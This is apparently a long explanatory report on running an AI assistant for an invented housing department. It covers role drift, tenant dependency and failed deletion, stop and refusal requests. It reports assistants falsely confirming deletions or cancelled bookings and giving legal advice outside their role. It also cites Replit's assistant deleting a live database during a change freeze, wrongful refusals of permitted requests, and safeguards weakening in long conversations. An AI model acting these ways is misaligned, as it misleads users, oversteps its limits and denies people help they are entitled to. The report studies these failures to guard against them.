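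The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain a series of choices, to estimate how likely each kind of reply was in each state. When users were distressed about their own feelings or actions, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The probability of a reply that set a boundary, disagreed or referred the person elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Across all states, boundaries and referrals made up 92% of the growth in such replies, and disagreement made up 8%. A simpler analysis of raw frequencies showed a clear fall in questions when the distress had an outside cause, but not when it was about the users' own feelings or actions.

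The participants might have changed over the four weeks, for example by bringing more serious problems. Chu and colleagues tested this in three ways. They first compared the mix of user states from week to week and found no detectable shift. They then recalculated each week's replies as if the mix had stayed as it was in week 1:

*R*ᵥᵥ = Σ *q*₁(*s*) × *r*ᵥᵥ(*s*)

where *q*₁(*s*) is the share of messages in state *s* in week 1, and *r*ᵥᵥ(*s*) is the share of replies to that state in week *w* that were follow-up questions. Questions fell by 6.3 percentage points on this measure, compared with 6.2 in the original data, so a changing mix did not cause the fall. Finally, a different judge model relabelled the conversations without seeing the first set of labels, and it too found a steady rise in boundaries, disagreement and referrals.

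The same calculation would help the housing department. Suppose tenants ask for a legal opinion in 5% of messages one month and 10% three months later, and the assistant gives legal advice in response to a tenth of those requests both times. Legal advice doubles from 0.5% to 1% of all replies, but it stays at 0.5% when the mix of requests is held constant. The increase comes from more tenants asking for legal advice, perhaps because the department has sent out more arrears letters, rather than from the assistant becoming more willing to give it.

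People can also disclose more serious things within the same category, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss this. The tests also don't rule out an unannounced update to the model, which a weekly run of fixed prompts might have revealed. The chatbot had only a minimal system prompt, so the study shows a change from its early behaviour, not a breach of an assigned role. For a housing assistant, more referrals could be what the role description requires.

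### Testing the remedies

The department can test a remedy on the arrears conversation before using it with tenants. Staff save the conversation up to the message that led to reply 8, then generate the next reply 50 times with the remedy and 50 times without it. If the assistant gives legal advice in 20 replies without the remedy and 4 with it, the remedy probably works for that situation. Staff should repeat the test on other conversations, because one conversation shows only one way the assistant can leave its role.

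**Reminders** have the most direct evidence. *ContextEcho* inserted short texts into ten coding sessions and scored the answers of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the same scale from 0 to 3:

| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Unrelated instructions, such as how to convert units | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| A reminder of the assistant's role, with an example of the required format | 2.91 |
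| The same rules before the session and again just before the question | 2.99 |

Even an irrelevant interruption helped, so the department's test should include one for comparison. The successful reminder also told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which practically answers a question about its favourite programming language. A reminder that only restated the session's goal lost its effect as the session went on. In another test, a reminder about identity alone restored the usual answers to personal questions, but the model followed the one-command rule only about 30% of the time. Adding a worked example raised this to at least 93%. The department should therefore remind the assistant of the specific rule at risk ("do not assess whether a notice is valid; offer a housing officer") and show it a suitable reply.

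**Fresh sessions** remove the earlier conversation but may not remove the cause of the drift. Chu's participants returned each week to a chatbot that remembered them, and its replies still shifted. The department would also have to clear or review the stored notes. If the tenant then asks the same legal question, the assistant may give the same bad answer, and the tenant will have had to explain everything twice.

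**Length limits** look weaker still. In the care study, sessions about a person's past averaged 21 turns, counting both speakers, and sessions on physical wellness averaged 20. Yet the judge labelled only 2% of the assistant's turns as drift in the sessions about the past, compared with 24% in those on physical wellness. The subject and rules of the session evidently mattered more than its length. A limit of seven replies would have prevented the legal advice in the arrears conversation, but it would also cut off tenants who need a long explanation of a complicated form.

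**Handing over to staff** is the right remedy when the tenant needs something the role description reserves for people. The best time is when the tenant first asks about the notice, before the assistant has written anything the tenant might rely on. Since the latest message seems to matter so much, the department could have a second model check each new message for legal questions and each draft reply for legal advice. The care study also suggests tracking which steps the assistant has completed, so that software could hold back a reply about arrears until the assistant has offered to refer the tenant to an officer.

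Hand-over works only if the department has staff to receive it. If 2% of the 50,000 weekly conversations raised a legal question and each took an officer ten minutes, they would take about 167 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. The department could reserve immediate hand-over for tenants with a hearing date or an eviction notice, and give the others the contact details of an independent advice service.

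## Dependency across repeated sessions

An assistant that keeps to its role in every reply can still do harm if a tenant comes to depend on it. Dependency means reliance that displaces a person's relationships, judgement or obligations, or that the person can't easily reduce. Heavy use alone is not dependency, since a tenant may write every day for a fortnight because they have no heating.

### Why one conversation is not enough

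Dependency is hard to judge from a single conversation. A reviewer may see a dependent tenant ask a sensible question and get a correct answer, without seeing that this was the tenant's sixtieth conversation that month or that the tenant used to ask a sister instead. Someone who writes "I can't cope without you" at two in the morning may seem dependent, but may only have had a bad night and not come back for months.

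Averages across all users can also hide growing dependency. Suppose signs of emotional reliance appear in 10% of one tenant's conversations in January and 60% in March, while another tenant goes from 60% to 10%. If both have the same number of conversations each month, the average is 35% in both months, although the first tenant may have become dependent.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, avoided this problem by following heavy users individually for up to three months. For each user and each sign, they fitted a straight line:

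*s*ᵤ(*d*) = *a*ᵤ + *b*ᵤ*d*

Here *s*ᵤ(*d*) is the share of user *u*'s conversations on day *d* that contain the sign, *a*ᵤ is the starting level, and *b*ᵤ is the change per day. A positive *b*ᵤ means the sign is becoming more common for that person. The researchers plotted these slopes only for people who were active on at least 14 days, because a slope fitted to three or four points is unreliable.

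The invented housing department would need to look at the level as well as the slope, because a tenant whose share stays at 60% all year has a slope of zero. Phang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a rise came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in the user's life.

### Indicators and their innocent explanations

| Indicator | Innocent explanation | What makes it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
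| Frequent use | A long repair or a run of forms | Daily use continues after the problem is solved |
| Long sessions | Slow typing, a second language or a difficult form | The tenant keeps talking with no question left to ask |
| Night use | Shift work, a new baby or an office that closes at five | The tenant mentions losing sleep over the conversations |
| Failed attempts to cut down | A new housing problem brought the tenant back | The tenant describes several attempts over several weeks |
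| Withdrawal from people | Illness, bereavement or escape from a violent partner | The tenant has stopped answering friends because the assistant is easier |
| Decisions handed over | The tenant doesn't know the housing rules | The tenant asks what to do about ordinary personal matters and does it |
| Distress when the service changes | The change broke something just before a deadline | The distress continues after the service works again |

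Frequency, duration and time of day are the easiest indicators of dependency to count, but they are the weakest evidence of it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that how dependent people felt on AI did not match time-based measures. Questionnaires about control give better evidence. The one in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) includes questions about whether people feel an urge to use their AI companion more and more, whether they need more of it to get the same pleasure, and whether they would feel bad without it. Chat logs contain this information only if users volunteer it.

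Handing over decisions is easier to see in the text. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Many of these users also worried about message limits or losing the conversation. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed. Relying on Claude could have caused that collapse, but the collapse could equally be why they turned to Claude.

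Users' distress about changes to an assistant is hard to interpret. In a survey by Phang and colleagues with 4,076 responses, heavy and ordinary users both appeared sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, heavy users slightly more so. Updates also sometimes make an assistant worse, so a complaint about one may be reasonable.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies of March 2025

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies: an analysis of live ChatGPT traffic and a controlled trial. Together they are still the most detailed public attempt to measure emotional reliance on a general-purpose assistant.

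The traffic study ran about 36 million automatic classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the conversations. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT. The heavy-user group included anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any one day, and a random sample of voice users was the comparison group. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of them flagged a conversation, narrower classifiers checked for related signs, such as pet names or requests for support.

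Among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the typical person almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs were concentrated in about the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half their conversations. For most people, the signs stayed about as frequent or became less frequent over time, but for a small group they became more frequent. These correlations from observed use don't show that ChatGPT made anyone dependent.

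In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

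| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either voice against text | Yes | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use, after adjusting for time spent |
| Personal against open-ended conversations | Yes | Slightly more loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use, after the same adjustment |
| More daily use against less | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with people |
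| End of the trial against the start | No | Less loneliness, but also less time with people |

The result that drew most attention, about daily use, is a correlation, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot for longer because they are lonely. The last comparison has no control group, since everyone used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the changes. Even the voice result is less secure than it looks, because people spent more time with the voices than with text (6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice, 4.4 for text). Adjusting for time spent, which the assignment itself changed, weakens the benefit of randomisation.

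The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use, such as talking to an assistant for four hours every night. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

### Later studies, including benefits and null results

Taking an assistant away from some of its existing users is a better way to find out how it affects them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not company.

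The group that gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, although 29% of participants did not answer that survey. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on emotional state or broader well-being during the experiment. In the two-week group, 42% described little or no change in their social lives, about the same share as described an improvement.

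People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used AI for longer each day did not. This is another reason to doubt a rule based on minutes of daily use. The participants knew which group they were in. They had also all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to stop probably did not sign up.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it joked, claimed feelings and showed personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants initially rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk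 to 4 points by the end. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warmer versions. The trial detected no effect of a month of warmth on emotional or social health.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking for the model fell while this sadness rose. Two trends that can each rise or fall combine in only four ways, so random ups and downs would also put many people in that group, and the 23% is not an estimate of how many were dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

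Other trials found no effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

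Some chatbots have helped their users. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, found improvements in loneliness and belonging, though the effects were very small (0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units). *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that one month after a single chatbot session, distress scores had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. A single session can't show the effects of repeated use, but the result is a good reason not to treat every emotional conversation as a warning sign.

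The longest study is correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with the chatbots spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. Engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. A cross-sectional study described in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) found that, within one group, attachment to a companion went with both higher well-being and a less clear sense of self.

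The average effects in these trials are small in both directions. These averages can't rule out serious harm to a few people, because a trial of several hundred volunteers would include very few of them, and those few might drop out before it ends.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to the definition of dependency used here. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 1.2 million people.

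The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change such low rates considerably, and that its detection has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. The figure also covers only one week. If the same people appear every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million, but if they change, it is much higher. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new estimate of attachment.

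Sharma and colleagues instead measured "disempowerment potential", the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked for signs that this distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. The rates below are shares of their 1.5 million conversations.

| Category | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it became actual |
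|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only Claude to say what is right | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

For the last column, the researchers also checked conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the column before it. Its figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

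Users rated such conversations favourably even when they had adopted a false belief. But ratings fell well below the usual level when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

Disempowerment was more common where users also showed attachment, reliance, vulnerability or a habit of treating Claude as an authority. The 0.076% figure is a share of single conversations, not a rate of dependency, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% of users.

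### A review rule for the housing department

Suppose 40,000 different tenants use the invented department's assistant over four weeks, and 60 of them are dependent on it. That is OpenAI's 0.15%, borrowed for the arithmetic; a housing assistant might well have fewer. A trained reviewer looks at a tenant's record when both of these are true:

- The tenant used the assistant on at least 12 of the past 28 days.
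- In at least two different weeks, the judge model found that the tenant was avoiding people in favour of the assistant, had tried and failed to use it less, or was asking it to make personal decisions.

Night use and session length don't count. The table compares the full rule with its first condition alone, using invented figures.

| Rule | Dependent tenants found | Other tenants flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
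|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days of use | 48 of 60 | 1,200 | 4% |
| 12 days of use and signs in two weeks | 36 of 60 | 54 | 40% |

Even the better rule is wrong more often than it is right. Reviewers find that the 54 tenants it wrongly catches fall into four groups:

- 21 have an urgent problem and can't get through to the department by phone. They write things like "you're the only one who answers", which is a fair description of the service.
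- 14 are disabled or have limited English and use the assistant for nearly everything they write.
- 11 are relatives or support workers who handle several people's cases from one account.
- 8 were joking or describing someone else, and the judge misread them.

The rule also misses 24 dependent tenants. Half of them use the assistant on fewer than 12 days. The others use it often but write only about rent and repairs, so no classifier could find them from the text. Some of these tenants may have stopped returning their support worker's calls, which the worker is much more likely to notice. The department therefore lets staff ask for a review and tenants ask for help themselves.

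The 90 reviews take half an hour each, or 45 hours every four weeks. The most useful finding may be that 21 tenants can't get through by phone, because the department can fix that without deciding whether anyone is dependent.

### Protection or intrusion

Supporters of monitoring can point out that continued use is poor evidence of benefit. Kirk's participants grew sadder at the end of conversations with models they found less appealing, and some people in Sharma's data were pleased with conversations that had misled them. Companies also have commercial reasons not to monitor dependence too closely. Platformer notes that while OpenAI tries to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users, it is also building products that people will feel they can't do without.

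However, adults are entitled to habits and attachments that other people find strange, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. Protective measures also affect people who don't need them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2025 that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems (quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*). Finding attachment also means analysing people's most private conversations over months. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion in their traffic study by storing only the classifiers' labels, but those labels were still tied to individual users.

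Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a user is flagged as possibly dependent. A private offer of help that the person can refuse is a small intrusion compared with a note in an official file. The difference matters more for a housing department than for most companies, because the department also decides who gets a home. Tenants might stop asking about arrears if they feared that the word "dependent" would appear in their case file.

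The invented department tells tenants about the rule in advance and lets them opt out. It keeps the flags separate from case files and bans their use in any decision about a tenancy. If two reviewers agree there is cause for concern, a staff member offers the tenant a call. If the tenant says no, the department doesn't ask again for three months.

### What seems to help

Break prompts are the easiest response to implement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break came out of the 2025 research. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement lists the reminders among its improvements but gives no separate result for them. People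 can dismiss a reminder, and one that depends on session length would never reach a tenant who has ten short conversations a day.

There is more evidence on changed replies, but most of it is about the replies rather than the people who read them. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its emotional-reliance guidelines by about 80% in live traffic. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score on a deliberately difficult test rose from 0.507 to 0.976. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than with the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they reviewed. Platformer criticised one of OpenAI's model answers, which tells a user that they deserve human connection but then invites them to keep talking by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier than talking to people.

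In Kirk's trial, people who talked to the less warm versions reported less sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and found them just as helpful. A plain, polite manner would therefore probably have little downside for the housing assistant. But a colder manner could upset people. Among those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Turning off the model's memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

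The best evidence on human contact is indirect. Some of Zhao's participants said that without AI they took their questions to friends, family or colleagues. But the experiment removed the assistant and did not test whether an assistant can persuade people to contact someone. A phone number is easy to ignore, and OpenAI told Platformer that it was exploring ways for users to reach a helpline or an emergency contact at the press of a button. The department has staff who can ring the tenant, which is better than giving out a number. It should not cut off access to the assistant to push the tenant towards human contact, since sudden withdrawal can itself cause harm.

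The department could test these responses by randomly offering some flagged tenants a call and others a break reminder, then asking a month later whether they are in touch with other people. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about such experiments and agree to take part. The main obstacle is finding enough tenants. The department would need about 160 dependent tenants in each group to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who are back in touch, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power. It finds 36 every four weeks, many of them repeats from the month before, so it would probably have to run the trial jointly with other cities.

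## Requests to delete, stop or refuse that fail

A tenant who wants to depend less on the assistant may start by asking it to forget what they have told it. The assistant will probably reply that it has, but this may be false. It can also falsely confirm that it has cancelled a booking or stopped keeping notes. When it should refuse a request for legal advice, it may answer anyway, and it may refuse to explain a form that it should have explained.

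### Where a deletion request has to go

Suppose a tenant of the invented housing department mentions a new address in a conversation and later asks the department to delete it. By then the address may be in the transcript, a reply that repeated it, a note saved for later sessions, last night's backup and the developer's servers. According to *PersistBench* (2026), some products write such notes after each message and others at the end of the session, and many insert all of a user's notes into every new session. If the software writes notes at the end, it may save the address after the tenant has asked for its deletion, so the department has to check again after the session closes.

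The deadlines in this table are the invented department's own.

| Where the address may be | What the department can erase | Deadline | What the assistant can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The message, and replies that repeat or rely on it | 1 day | It no longer appears in your conversations |
| Memory | Notes and summaries written from the message | 1 day | I won't use those notes in new conversations |
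| Search index | The entry and its numerical form, from which software can often recover the text | 1 day | Searches no longer return it |
| Logs | Transcripts and tool records, unless a complaint or the law requires them | 30 days | They will go by this date, or we must keep them for this reason |
| Backups | Usually only whole copies, as they expire | 90 days | The last copy expires on this date |
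| Vendors | Whatever the contract and the vendor's settings allow | 30 days | We have asked the vendor to delete it |
| Training data and model | The record in future training data, but not reliably its effect on a trained model | Next training run | We can't promise to remove it from a trained model |

The 30 days for vendors matches OpenAI's published policy. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that OpenAI removes deleted ChatGPT conversations and API logs from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their messages. OpenAI also doesn't train on business data by default, which matters because keeping an address out of training is much easier than removing it afterwards.

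Operators often can't edit their backups, but they can encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key, which makes every copy of that record unreadable. However, a summary that the model wrote from the record has a different key and stays readable. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) presents a system in which the key to each note also depends on the keys to everything the model read while writing it. Destroying one key therefore locks every note that could contain the deleted fact. In a test with 71 planted secrets, someone with all the files and current keys could recover 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own key, and none with the new system.

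The drawback is that the system also destroys harmless notes. If people delete a random share *p* of their messages, a note written from *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − *p*)^*f*

If people delete 1% of messages, a note written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from 100 has a 37% chance. The housing department can lose fewer notes by having the model write each one from only a few messages. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, this also improved the model's answers, and the model could rewrite lost notes from the remaining messages. The tests used small models, and larger ones may copy secrets into their notes more or less often.

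### What happens when users ask an assistant to forget

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples of failed requests to forget or delete information in three products. A user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it brought the fact up in the next exchange. A Copilot user removed a fact from "Saved memories" and the assistant said it would not retain it, but the fact was still in the chat history and came up again. A Gemini user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the assistant's earlier replies still revealed the location.

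These are single examples, but a larger test also had poor results. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 135 deletion requests to six memory systems and to models that reread the whole conversation. No combination of system and model passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The test was strict: an assistant had to withhold the fact even under hostile questioning, still know unrelated facts and, in most cases, still be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. On direct questions alone, success ranged from 7% to 54%.

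Most of the systems never treated a request to forget something as an instruction to delete it. The simplest one stored "please forget my address" as another message. Some others removed or withheld too much. When one model failed to give a fact the user wanted it to keep, it answered "I don't have that information" in 66 of the 81 cases.

The department should therefore not let the model write the confirmation. Software can send a fixed message after each data store reports that the deletion worked, and the message should name any store that still has a copy. If the record is wrong, the tenant may need it corrected rather than deleted.

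### Stored facts and inferred facts

An assistant may guess an answer correctly without having stored the information. Ohrimenko asked two models about invented authors without giving the models any information, and a judge model still marked about a third of the answers correct. For questions about invented people's personal details, it marked under 2% correct. A tester therefore needs to know how often the assistant would guess correctly.

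The assistant may also work out a deleted fact from what remains. Suppose a tenant asks the department to delete a message about owning a cat, but a request to fit a cat flap stays in the repair log. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this with 456 invented secrets in long conversations, using two measures:

- Native recovery (*N*) is how often the assistant gives the secret when it uses its own search.
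- Residual recovery (*R*) is how often the same model gives the secret when researchers hand it every related record that survives.

If native recovery is *N* and residual recovery is *R*, ordinary questions miss at least (*R* − *N*)/*R* of the recoverable secrets. In a simple store of separate messages, the researchers first deleted only the messages that stated each secret. Native recovery fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, but residual recovery stayed above 96%. They then deleted ten more messages per secret, chosen by a model. With one of the four models they tried, native recovery was then 10% and residual recovery 44%, so ordinary questions would have missed about three-quarters of the recoverable secrets.

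The researchers wrote the conversations to include about 16 ways to work out each secret, and real conversations may give away less. Still, the department can promise only to delete the message about the cat and the notes made from it, because someone may work out the fact from a repair record it has to keep.

### A test with planted facts

The department can test deletion with harmless invented facts, such as a cat called Brindle-4471. Nobody could guess the number, so if it reappears after deletion, some part of the service has kept it. The test needs three accounts:

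1. Staff mention the cat in accounts A and B, but not in C, and end the session.
2. They ask for deletion in account A only. They identify the message by its time, without repeating the cat's name.
3. In new sessions on all three accounts, they ask for the cat's name and whether the tenant has a pet. They repeat this a week and a month later.
4. They search every data store for "Brindle-4471", including old backups and the record of the deletion request.
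5. They ask about two other facts in account A that the assistant should still know.

| A: deletion requested | B: no deletion | C: never told | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | Knows | Doesn't know | The deletion failed |
| Doesn't know | Knows | Doesn't know | The assistant no longer finds the fact, but a copy may remain |
| Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | The assistant probably never stored the fact, so the test shows nothing about deletion |
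| Knows | Knows | Knows | The assistant is guessing, or the accounts share data |

Account B follows the method of Xie and colleagues, who ran every conversation with and without the deletion request so that they would not mistake poor memory for successful deletion. The second step avoids a problem that Ohrimenko found. After the user asked one model to delete a set of facts, its accuracy on questions about them rose from 89% to 95%, possibly because the requests repeated the facts.

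Searching the data stores matters because copies of deleted information can remain even when the assistant's answers no longer reveal it. Ameur and colleagues gave an open-source memory program, mem0, six messages containing three secrets, then deleted every matching memory. No live memory contained a secret afterwards, but all three were still in the program's files because its delete function had copied the old text into a history table.

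An answer can change after a deletion without the deleted record leaking. In *Ghost Echoes* (2026), a deleted record never came back in search results, but the other passages returned by the search changed. The test should also cover the whole service, not just the model. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), five of six model versions trained to forget certain facts gave better answers about those facts when connected to a stored memory.

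### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

Sometimes the law requires a company to keep what a user has asked it to delete. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want ChatGPT's replies as evidence. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June a district judge refused to reconsider the order and accepted the inference that some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

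According to OpenAI, the preservation order affected people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not Enterprise or Edu customers. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. In October 2025 the company said only a small legal and security team could see the retained data.

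In a related dispute over older conversations, Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that in January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. The logs date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they are not the deleted conversations that the company had to preserve in 2025. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes one of their lawyers accusing it of "hiding and destroying evidence", and Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the accusations include deleting ChatGPT logs.

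For more than four months, an unconditional promise to delete a conversation within 30 days would have been false for most ChatGPT users. The housing department could face the same conflict if a tenant asks for deletion during an eviction case. It should keep a list of legal holds and tell the tenant when one applies.

### Stop requests and opt-outs

When a request to stop fails, harm can follow within seconds. In the incident collection that Wang and colleagues analysed, a journalist spent two hours in 2023 trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return to ordinary search while it declared its love. In 2025, Replit's programming assistant deleted a customer's live database during a declared freeze on changes.

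A model receives "stop" as one more piece of text and may not act on it, so the department should enforce stop requests in software. When a tenant turns down an inspection, the software cancels the booking, blocks the assistant from making another without the tenant's consent, and checks that the booking system has recorded the change. A stop button should also cancel any pending actions.

An opt-out is a request to stop a whole kind of processing, such as keeping notes between sessions or using conversations for training. It usually applies only from the day it is made, so a tenant who turns memory off may also need to ask the department to delete the old notes. The department can test the setting by turning memory off, mentioning another marked fact and checking for it in a new session. The fact should not be in memory, though it may still be in the logs.

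Tenants may complain that the assistant knew something personal even though memory was off. There is little public evidence of this. Ohrimenko's closest example is the Copilot case, in which the user had cleared one store but the fact was still in the chat history. Staff should check whether the detail came from earlier in the same conversation, from the case system or from a guess before they conclude that the setting has failed.

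### Two refusal error rates

An assistant's refusals can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own rate. The missed-refusal rate, *m*, is the share of requests it should refuse that it answers instead. The wrongful-refusal rate, *w*, is the share of requests it should answer that it refuses. If *s* is the share of requests that it should refuse, the total refusal rate is

*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)*w*

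The total can stay the same while both errors get worse. Suppose 1,500 of the department's 50,000 weekly conversations contain a request that the assistant should refuse:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| Missed refusals | 150 (10%) | 450 (30%) |
| Wrongful refusals | 650 (1.3%) | 950 (2.0%) |
| Total refusals | 2,000 (4%) | 2,000 (4%) |

A control chart of total refusals would show nothing unusual, even though 300 more tenants a week get answers they should not have had and another 300 are wrongly turned away. Making a filter stricter or more lenient normally reduces one error and increases the other, so if both rise, the assistant has probably become worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

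Wrongful refusals are fairly easy to measure. If officers read 200 of the week's 2,000 refusals, they should find about 65 wrongful ones before the change and 95 after it. Missed refusals are much harder to find, because a sample of 200 from the other 48,000 conversations would contain about one before the change and two after it. The department therefore needs test prompts with known answers, preferably in pairs, such as "What notice period does the guidance give?" and "Is my notice invalid?" The assistant should answer the first and offer to refer the user to an officer for the second.

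### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its rules. The company also said it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had rated it as less serious than it was.

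That statement dates from August 2025 and gives no rates, so it doesn't show how large the problem is in current models. The *ContextEcho* tests are more recent, but they measured style and instruction-following rather than refusals.

The department should measure the effect in its own service. Staff can take saved conversations, add the same pair of test questions after the 1st, 10th and 30th message, and calculate the rates of missed and wrongful refusals at each point. If only missed refusals increase as conversations get longer, a check on each draft reply may help. If wrongful refusals increase too, a stricter filter would probably make the service worse for tenants with long, complicated problems.

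### What the housing department measures

The department reports five figures each month. The results here are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Time from the request until the live service, and then the last store, confirms deletion | 58 of 60 requests cleared the live service within a day; 3 older ones missed the 90-day limit for backups |
| Recurrence after deletion | Share of planted facts that reappear within 30 days | 0 of 60 |
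| Ignored stop requests | Share of stop requests followed by an action they should have prevented | 3 of 120 |
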